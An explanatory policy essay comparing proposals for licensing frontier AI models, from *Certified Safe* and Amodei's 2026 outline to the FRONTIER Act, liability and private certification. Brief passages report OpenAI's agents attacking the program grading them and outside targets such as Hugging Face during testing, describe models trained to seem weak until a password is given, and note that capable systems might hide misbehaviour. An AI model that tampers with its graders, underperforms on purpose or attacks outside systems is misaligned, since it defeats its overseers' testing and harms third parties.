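Most products reach the market without anyone's permission. If a product hurts people, its maker may have to pay compensation, which gives makers a reason to be careful. This works poorly when the harm is irreversible or too large for any company to pay for. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier models, adds that developers collect most of the reward when a model succeeds, while everyone else bears most of the risk of a catastrophe. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore take bigger risks than the public would choose.

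*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) explains why mistakes with AI models are especially hard to correct. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them because nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread easily, since training one is expensive but running a copy is cheap. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. Meta had no way to get every copy back. The leak did no catastrophic harm, but a more dangerous model could leak in the same way.

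Licensing also requires a company to show that its product is safe enough, whereas ordinarily an official who wants to stop the company must show that the product is dangerous. If nobody can tell, the company has to wait. The evidence about AI is often poor, so this rule would decide many cases. That appeals to people who fear a catastrophe but alarms people who expect officials to refuse whatever they do not understand.

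### The proposals of 2023

Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April 2023 that "we need a licensing regime". He worried about companies freely sharing powerful models, including with America's competitors, and wanted guarantees of security before deployment. In written answers for his hearing before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported licensing requirements, with risk assessments before deployment, like those in other safety-critical industries.

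In September the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative outline, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The framework would have created an independent body to license developers and audit applicants. Developers would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. They would also have had to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy and limitations.

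The Center for AI Policy, which supported Hawley and Blumenthal's outline, says in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that the outline gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. GPT-4 was among the best models at the time and is now far behind, so the example shows how quickly such a rule could start to apply to ordinary products. The outline, which never became law, also left open how good a company's risk management would have to be.

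Anderljung and colleagues had published their paper that summer. Its 24 contributors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper is more cautious about licensing than its place in the debate might suggest. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They also thought that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might create burdens out of proportion to the danger.

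They wanted governments to develop safety standards and hire experts first. A regulator that knows much less than the companies may come to depend on them, which can lead to regulatory capture, where its decisions favour their interests. They also accepted that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that if licensing became necessary, a licence for deployment alone might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Staff and paid testers also use it before then, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. A developer may also never release a model, and instead use it privately to make other products to sell. Recursive self-improvement has made the last reason much stronger since 2023.

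### One application from start to finish

*Certified Safe* gives the fullest account of how a licensing scheme might work. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for approving new aircraft designs, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration approving models instead. A company might, for example, want to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the plan's compute threshold.

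The company first discusses the project informally with the regulator and reports how much computation it expects to use. At this stage officials consider only the planned model, mainly its size, although they could also call in a smaller model with an unusual design. A company might lie about the figure, but *Certified Safe* expects that officials could catch it, because training on this scale requires a great deal of money and one of a small number of data centres. Better training methods are a harder problem because they could let a dangerous model fall below the threshold, as they could under California's SB 27. By late 2023 a model with 7 billion weights could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

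Next, the company applies for authorisation to train. It describes the model's design, data and intended uses, and forecasts the model's capabilities at a series of checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training). The company's safety measures must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast, and it must show that its data centres can resist theft. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this and can demand further information.

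The board judges the planned model and the developer's security together. It also considers the developer's experience, but only to decide how closely to supervise the project. Forecasts of what the model will be able to do are the weak point, because researchers can predict a model's overall performance fairly well from the computation that goes into it, but particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. If the board cannot verify that the forecasts are reasonable, it will probably refuse the license.

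If the board agrees, training begins under supervision. The company tests each checkpoint, and inspectors visit to check whether it is following the plan. When a result falls outside the forecast range, the company must revise its later forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can halt training in an extreme case, such as when the model matches the best in the world only a third of the way through. Inspectors now judge the developer's conduct as well as the model's progress. A company might skip some of the more expensive tests, and *Certified Safe* leaves open how reliably anyone would notice.

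While training continues, the regulator draws up the requirements that the model must meet before release. The FAA's requirements can be extremely specific. Emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. Nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent list for AI. *Certified Safe* doesn't offer one, and describes writing it as perhaps the most serious difficulty. Officials would need to anticipate every important way the model could do harm, including ways nobody has yet seen. Several risks that look tolerable separately might also combine.

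After training, the company runs the agreed experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, so its staff can repeat a secret sample of the experiments and add their own tests. Although these tests assess the model, the result depends on the developer's honesty. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI company could similarly submit one model and deploy another, or train a model to seem weak until someone enters a password.

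The model might also undermine the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do in July 2026 when they attacked the program grading them. Even without tampering, the results would leave a lot of uncertainty. The FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from debris and other hazards of a space launch at 0.0001, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure for a frontier model.

If the model meets every requirement, the board approves it and specifies where and how the company may deploy it. Any other deployment is illegal. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use that avoids the requirement. The plan treats failure mostly as something to fix. That is sensible for small faults, but by this point the company has spent heavily on training, and officials would be under great pressure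 to find some use they could approve.

The company also has the finished model on its computers, so it could quietly let its engineers use the model whatever the board decides. *Certified Safe* lists this as a problem that needs much more work, and recommends protecting whistleblowers. An employee finally told regulators about Volkswagen's devices.

Once the model is in use, the regulator and the company keep testing it, because new techniques can make an existing model more capable. The company reports incidents and admits inspectors, who check the model and the company's precautions. If they find serious problems, the regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke approval. Revocation can work well when the model runs only on the company's own servers, but it does little if the company has published the weights or thieves have already copied them.

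*Certified Safe* rates twelve practical difficulties and lists five as needing significant further work, including writing requirements and testing models against them. Being open about these gaps makes the plan more useful, but the gaps also mean that a regulator who adopted it today would often be relying on judgment where the FAA can rely on measurement.

### Licences for computers and applications

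ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes the development of superintelligence, would regulate more people than *Certified Safe*. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three kinds of licence:

- A training licence would apply to models above 10^25 operations. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk and for shutting the system down.
- A compute licence would apply to cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
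- An application licence would apply to developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare the product's purpose and the sector in which people would use it, and products very similar to existing ones would receive automatic approval.

An advantage of the compute licence is that a data centre's owner could notice an unlicensed training run that the developer was hiding. But the threshold is so low that about a hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it. Those chips would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many data centres that could not realistically train a frontier model alone. It might still be useful against a developer who split one large run among several providers, though it would create much more paperwork.

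ControlAI would also ban any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and would bar AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, even when the models are below the thresholds. But Amodei wrote in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. A strict reading of the second ban would therefore prohibit the way frontier developers work now. Like the Sanders bill, the proposal would license some systems and ban others.

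### The proposals of 2026

Dario Amodei's essay marked a change in what Anthropic wanted from governments. He had supported disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding regulation. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that AI posed serious risks to cybersecurity. Anderljung and colleagues had set roughly this condition in 2023, requiring evidence of large-scale danger and reason to think that milder rules were not enough.

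Amodei took the FAA as his model. A government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, would test the most powerful models for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending.

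The comparison with aviation makes the proposal sound slightly stricter than it is. An airline cannot put a new type of aircraft into service until the FAA has approved the design, whereas Amodei's outline would let the government block models it finds too dangerous. If the test results were inconclusive, the outcome might depend on how Congress worded that power. Until Amodei added his November principles, the proposal also let developers train a model and use it privately, provided they had strong security against theft. He had already warned in June that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and would then need stricter rules.

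OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days before Amodei's essay. The plan would eventually require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

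This is much weaker than the licensing that Altman supported in 2023, since the developer would still make the final decision. OpenAI reasonably argues that a new institution needs staff, money and technical skill before it takes on large responsibilities. That would justify waiting to give CAISI the power to block releases, but the blueprint never gives it that power. The deadline rule is worse, because a shortage of government staff would count in favour of release, whereas in aviation an unfinished inspection keeps the aircraft on the ground.

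Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, makes a similar criticism in a close reading also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. She notes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", and there is no agreed way to measure two of its central concerns, recursive self-improvement and loss of control.

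OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan's most practical worry is that Congress might do this before CAISI has working tests, which would remove the state rules and leave nothing effective in their place. Anthropic would oppose replacing state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own proposal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

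### What would count as adequate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the debate has neglected the quality of developers' safety work. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (summer 2026) objects that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This is a fair description of the law, since the state laws hold developers mainly to frameworks they write themselves.

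The main federal draft of that June would similarly have required large developers to publish a framework and obtain a form of third-party audit, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). ARI's complaint does not apply to every proposal, because *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator approve a developer's safety and security measures before training.

ARI also argues that the three leading developers have each abandoned or worked around some of their own safety commitments in the past two years. The Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. If officials are already deciding which models the public may use, a formal scheme is easier to justify, because companies would at least know the criteria.

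ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint published in August, separates the question of whether a developer has followed its safety framework from the question of whether the framework is good enough. ARI would let only the government answer the second. A federal regulator would set minimum standards, drawing on companies' best practices, its own technical analysis and independent research. It could raise the standards over time but never accept a lower margin of safety. Examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

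ARI's plan would let developers begin training without a licence. But if they disagreed with the regulator about whether a safeguard was adequate, they would generally have to stop the work in question while the dispute lasted. Senior officials could also halt development or deployment in an emergency. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Licensing would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their work was safe.

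The plan gives a regulator somewhere to start, because a practice that one company already uses is clearly feasible for others. But the best existing practice may still be inadequate, so ARI would allow the regulator to demand more than any company has yet done. The regulator would then need to know what would be enough, which is the same problem *Certified Safe* faces in trying to write requirements for release.

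### What applicants have to show

The five schemes differ over who can stop a model, but they ask developers for broadly similar things.

| Scheme | Evidence about the model | Evidence about the developer |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Capability forecasts; test results for each release requirement | Secure sites; cooperation with inspectors; incident reports |
| ControlAI | Intended use; shutdown procedures; no prohibited capabilities | Plans for managing risk |
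| Amodei | Outside tests for four risks | Strong security; regular attempts to break it; incident reports |
| OpenAI | CAISI's evaluation and a published response | Published safety framework; yearly audit; security; protection for whistleblowers |
| ARI | Evaluations in five areas of risk | Framework that meets federal standards; a named officer responsible for it; quarterly reports on automated research |

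Most of these requirements concern technical competence, and several others make developers more accountable by letting outsiders see what they are doing. Very few concern wisdom, meaning good judgment about whether to build something and the restraint to stop. ARI comes closest, since it would require a developer's framework to state when the developer would halt development or deployment. Under *Certified Safe*, companies that misbehave would face closer scrutiny the next time they apply, but new applicants would not need a record of good judgment.

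Officials can test a model more objectively than they can judge a company's character, and if they judged character they might favour companies they liked. Good intentions also do not prevent technical mistakes. Even so, every scheme leaves the developer to make important decisions when no inspector is present, such as whether to report an ambiguous warning or delay a release that a competitor is about to match. A reckless company with excellent engineers could satisfy most of the requirements in the table. None of them requires an applicant to show that it has ever given up a profitable model because the risk was too great.

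## The case against requiring permission to develop

Most opponents of licensing accept that AI can cause harm and want some regulation. They want governments to punish harm, protect the things AI could damage and make developers disclose what they know, but not to decide in advance who may build a model.

Suppose a rich company is training a very capable model. It has skipped the more expensive safety tests and guards the weights poorly, but nobody has been hurt yet. A licensing board could refuse to let it continue. People who oppose licensing need another way to deal with this company, or a good reason to accept the risk.

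### Defending the places where harm occurs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case against restricting development in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They classify licensing, export controls and bans on publishing model weights as "nonproliferation" because all three are meant to limit how many people can obtain a powerful capability.

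Opponents' main objection is that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, the cost keeps falling, and criminals and hostile states can ignore licensing rules. If weights leaked or someone found a much cheaper training method, a society that had relied on the barrier would have little other protection. Licensing could also make failures more damaging, because when many products run on a few approved models, a flaw in one model exposes every product that uses it, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. And only researchers at the approved companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

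Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb harm and keep working. Someone who gets help from AI to design a biological weapon still has to buy materials, find specialised equipment and master skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, or if the attacker used none. In cybersecurity, automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, but they have mostly helped defenders, because defenders know their own systems best.

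Kapoor and Narayanan warn in a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that restrictions tend to grow. They see no physical bottleneck for AI equivalent to the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors can monitor. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and perhaps also customers' access to models on the developers' own servers. They ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. The United States once tried to control encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

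That history is a good warning about overreach, but governments feared encryption mainly because it hid criminals' messages, and a model that could help start a pandemic is a different kind of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who concluded in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is not normal, partly because even developers cannot foresee what their models will be able to do. He also concluded that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

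Kapoor and Narayanan call government action "extraordinary" to the extent that it responds to harm that has not happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A licensing law passed by Congress would meet the first two criteria but not the third, so their criticism applies more strongly to emergency orders than to such a law.

Resilience would do nothing about the careless company, which would carry on while hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers prepared for whatever might go wrong. This could be enough if they finished in time, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that many of these organisations are poorly defended and that the American government has been bad at helping them. Supporters of licensing can reply that a barrier lasting only a few months is still useful if defenders work hard in that time. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, accepting that restricting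 access may help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

A harder problem is that resilience assumes enough of society survives to recover. Society can recover from a power grid failure, but not from human extinction or a permanent loss of control over an AI system. *AI as Normal Technology* concedes that some of its recommendations, including open releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these measures cautiously and would revise them if the evidence about AI changed.

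The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* is wrong. It disputes the claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without also aligning them, which means giving them aims that match human intentions. Much of the disagreement about licensing stems from these conflicting forecasts. Preparing to recover from mistakes with AI is probably the better investment if they will resemble past industrial disasters, but it is not enough if one mistake could be final.

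### The power that a licence would confer

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, worries more about what would happen if licensing worked than about whether it would fail. He was replying to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that had proposed licensing as one option.

He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee its users will do no harm with it. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore limit the public to a restricted service, such as a chatbot, rather than the model itself. Staff at the licensed companies would still have the full model and could modify it, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. If AI became as powerful as people fear, this small group could become more powerful than any government.

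Everyone else would then try to get the full model, by theft, bribery or infiltrating the companies. Ambitious people would also seek jobs on the licensing board, which Howard thinks might become the most powerful body in the world. He would rather give everyone access, so that the many people who want to protect others could use AI against the few who want to cause harm. He compares this to the Enlightenment, when societies took the risk of extending education and the vote to ordinary people.

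Howard considers two possible futures. If AI stops improving, licensing is unnecessary but does limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing gives that power to a few companies. The argument is clever because it uses the licensing side's own forecast against it. But open access is also most dangerous in the second future, because AI could let one person kill millions, which education and votes do not. Defenders may outnumber attackers by a thousand to one and still lose if a single attack is enough. Nobody could recall the model once it was public, as Meta found with LLaMA.

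Open models may not spread power as widely as Howard hopes. Atkinson (2025) disputes the claims that open-source generative AI breaks up oligopolies and democratises access, and argues that it can reinforce existing power. One possible reason is that free weights are of limited use to people who cannot afford the computers to run them. Atkinson would hold open models to the same legal standards as others, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research.

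Howard's worry about power has held up better than his confidence that there was plenty of time. He cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1 per cent, but some forecasters now expect AI to automate AI research completely in 2027. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski makes a more recent case for openness in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He concedes more than Howard did, accepting that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work at the frontier. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons with enough resources to compete. A licensing scheme could allow for this by licensing a public laboratory, although the public would still have to trust whoever ran it.

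Howard would let the careless company finish its model, because he thinks a model can cause harm only when someone uses it. Regulators would step in when someone connected the model to a hospital, chemical laboratory or other sensitive system. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets during testing, before any customer had connected them to anything. Howard could fairly say that running a test is a use, but his proposed checks would still have come too late.

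### What a licensing body would need to know

Some critics oppose licensing because they doubt that even a licensing body they trusted could do the job. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked who in government would enforce the rules, how officials would keep the rules from spreading to ever more systems, and what standards officials would apply when experts have not agreed on any. They also warned that the goals of AI rules, such as safety and privacy, can conflict, so a licensing body would have to choose between them.

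The most serious problem for licensing is setting a standard for acceptable risk. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past cases and no precise model of how one would happen. Experts' estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. An official who refused a licence because the risk was too high would be relying on somebody's personal judgment.

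Dean Ball, a policy researcher, adds in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the models being licensed keep changing, since developers update them almost weekly. Many thresholds also missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, since a company's habits and procedures last longer than any one product.

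Enforcement is another difficulty. Howard argued in 2023 that restrictions on computing power could not work, because volunteers could train a model together over the internet with the graphics chips in their gaming computers. If a good gaming chip performs 10^14 operations a second, a million of them running perfectly together would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. In practice, home internet connections would slow them down enormously, and an organiser would struggle to recruit a million people without the authorities noticing. The possibility of volunteer training is therefore a weak objection to licensing today's largest training runs, though it will become stronger if dangerous models need far less computation.

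Supporters of licensing can also point out that the alternatives require much of the same knowledge. An auditor has to know what good safety practice looks like, and so does a judge deciding whether a company was negligent. Their ignorance matters less when they can correct a mistake later. If the harm would be irreversible, it is unclear why ignorance should favour the company that wants to take the risk. But a licensing board that knows little may refuse safe projects and approve dangerous ones, and its approval could make the public less careful.

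### How 2026 changed some minds

Narayanan and Kapoor have revised their position since 2025, largely because of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI might improve in particular fields such as hacking.

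They now want companies to be legally liable for what their AI agents do. They also want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they describe as a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. They would spend more on control, which means tools such as monitoring and restricted access that limit what an AI agent can do even if it has bad aims. They think known control methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, but that controlling more capable agents will require new research.

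This is a considerable change, because standards for a company's internal conduct apply before any harm occurs. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not propose that companies obtain permission to train. They think the incidents support one of their original claims, that AI systems would misbehave visibly while still too clumsy to do serious damage, giving society time to respond. One year's incidents cannot establish that this will always happen. A more capable system might hide its misbehaviour better, as many safety researchers expect.

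In November Kapoor and Narayanan started a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, another computer scientist. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and plan to test for progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect very capable models to be widely available, and say that resilience "must become central".

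Amodei has gone further and now wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, while OpenAI has backed away from the licences it supported in 2023.

### Liability, audits and private certification

Liability is the oldest alternative to requiring permission, but opponents of licensing disagree about whom victims should be able to sue. Howard compares a model to other general-purpose tools and would generally hold the user responsible unless the toolmaker was negligent. Kapoor and Narayanan would hold the company responsible for its agents, which seems right when an agent attacks someone without a user asking it to.

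The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the largest harms because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $1 billion but adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, ten times the saving. But if the company is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million, so the shortcut still looks profitable. Compulsory insurance could make the company bear more of the cost, but insurers would have no record of similar disasters on which to base premiums. Victims may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm, and nobody could sue if the disaster killed everyone.

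Transparency rules can expose a careless company earlier. If it has to publish its safety tests, then customers, journalists and employees can see which ones are missing. An audit makes it harder for the company to lie about them. But publication and audits both depend on someone else having the power and the will to act. A company in a close race might accept a week of bad publicity to reach the market first.

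Ball's proposal tries to give companies a reason to behave well. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers, and a developer could choose one and submit to its oversight. A developer that met a higher standard of care than the law ordinarily requires would receive a certificate protecting it from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so a bad approach would not bind the whole industry. The proposal includes safeguards against bodies that try to attract business by being lenient.

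This arrangement could adapt more quickly than a government agency, and it would cover a company's research and internal models as well as its products. Ball also accepts, unlike Howard, that regulating uses of AI is not enough. But the scheme is voluntary, and its protection is least attractive to the careless companies that most need oversight. A company that declined to join would remain open to lawsuits, but for the reasons above, a careless one may not worry much about them. Some people harmed by a customer's misuse would also be unable to claim from a certified developer, and the customer may have no money. Ball aims only for "a modicum of order", since he thinks complete control over AI development is unachievable.

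### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would impose extensive duties without requiring a development licence. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the Sanders bill, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress convenes in January.

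The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would place developers in three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers before it.

| Tier | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report by the time of release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | A published safety framework; a yearly audit; a disclosure statement and fee |
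| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The disclosure statement resembles New York's, and the bill likewise gives officials no ground for refusing it.

The bill does require a licence, with a fitness test, for the "independent verification organisations" that assess the largest developers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it would judge a developer's safety work. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke the licence if the verifier had approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. The arrangement resembles Ball's system of private bodies, except that the largest developers could not opt out and the protection from lawsuits would go to the verifiers instead of the developers.

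If our careless company is in the top tier, it files its statement and starts training. A verifier inspects its records, staff and systems, finds that the weights are badly protected, and sends its report to the company and the department at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the response is adequate. The company must also publish a redacted report. The bill does not itself require the company to make the recommended corrections, although regulations written under it might.

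The company could refuse and continue, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who found such a risk would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

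This power is the bill's best answer to the complaint that remedies arrive after the catastrophe. It covers training and applies to small developers as well as large ones. It may also be broader than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk that exists now may therefore qualify even if the disaster is not close. A Secretary who read the definition that way could stop a company for leaving a dangerous model easy to steal.

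Supporters of licensing would still object that the government has to find and prove the danger. At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for it, so in doubtful cases the company could keep training. The first compulsory assessments might also come more than a year after Congress passed the bill, since the department would first have to write rules and license verifiers.

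The bill also has the measurement problem. It requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can ground this calculation in evidence. Opponents of licensing who object to a licensing board for this reason cannot consistently trust a private verifier to make the same calculation, unless they think competing verifiers will learn faster or make mistakes that matter less.

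The middle tier has a different weakness. Auditors would check whether a company that spent $9 billion on AI development over three years had followed its own framework, which would have to meet federal minimum requirements, but no verifier would assess whether its precautions were adequate. The department could raise the spending and computing thresholds by regulation, but the bill doesn't let it lower them. If better training methods let a smaller company build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the company would have none of these duties, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it until Congress changed the law.

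## Must the ability to govern a technology keep pace with its power?

The case for holding developers back starts from the idea that governance should keep pace with power. Some people take this to mean that governance must come first, so that nobody builds a dangerous technology until society can manage it. Others take it to mean that governance must grow at the same rate as power. The most lenient version lets governance fall behind for years, provided it catches up before the technology does irreversible harm.

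Suppose a company could train a model that finds security flaws in almost any software. If governance must come first, the company should wait until banks and hospitals can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. If equal pace is enough, the company may go ahead while defences are improving as quickly as models. If governance only has to catch up in time, the company may go ahead even if defences are falling behind, as long as people could still repair the damage.

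### A worked example

To illustrate how much depends on the choice, suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to power divided by governance capacity, and starts at 0.1 per cent. That figure is made up, not an estimate of the real risk.

If a technology's power doubles every year and the capacity to govern it doubles every two years, then after ten years power has grown about 1,000 times and capacity 32 times. The yearly risk of catastrophe, assumed to be proportional to the ratio of power to capacity, has grown 32 times, from 0.1 to 3.2 per cent. The chance that the catastrophe has happened by then is about 9 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent before the end of the sixteenth year.

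If power and capacity grow equally fast, the risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance of surviving *n* years is 0.999^*n*, which drops below one half after about 693 years. Lasting safety therefore requires capacity to grow faster than power, although the difference can be small. If the yearly risk halved every 50 years, the total risk over all future time would be about 7 per cent.

On the same numbers, a pause would be useful mainly for the work people do during it. Suppose developers stop increasing AI's power in year ten, when the risk of catastrophe is 3.2 per cent a year. If the capacity to govern AI keeps doubling every two years, the total risk from then on is about 9 per cent. But if people also stop improving governance, perhaps because the danger no longer seems urgent, the risk stays at 3.2 per cent a year and the chance of catastrophe passes one half in about 22 years.

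Power and governance capacity have no agreed units, and the real risk may not be proportional to their ratio. The example also assumes that power and capacity grow independently, which may be badly wrong because new technology can make a society richer and better at protecting itself.

### When faster growth could make people safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress often lowers the total risk of catastrophe. Their simplest model treats progress as a series of levels, each with its own yearly risk, so the total risk at a level depends on how long people stay there. If the yearly risk is 0.5 per cent, staying ten years carries a total risk of about 5 per cent, and staying five years about half that. Staying for ever at any level with a constant risk makes catastrophe eventually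 certain.

This helps only if later levels become safe enough. If they don't, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a reason to expect safety to improve, using this hazard function:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ is the yearly risk, δ̄ is a constant that sets its scale, and A is the level of technology, which also sets how much people could consume. People consume a share x of that and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous product. The exponents α and β measure how strongly technology raises the risk and how strongly restraint lowers it. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the risk, while halving x cuts it to a quarter.

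Long-term survival is possible in this model under two conditions. The first is that β is greater than α, so a society could make itself safer by keeping its standard of living constant and spending all its new wealth on safety. The second is that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, is above 1. Rich people then gain so little from becoming richer that they will give up a growing share of their wealth to stay alive. When both conditions hold and governments choose the best policy, faster growth lowers total risk.

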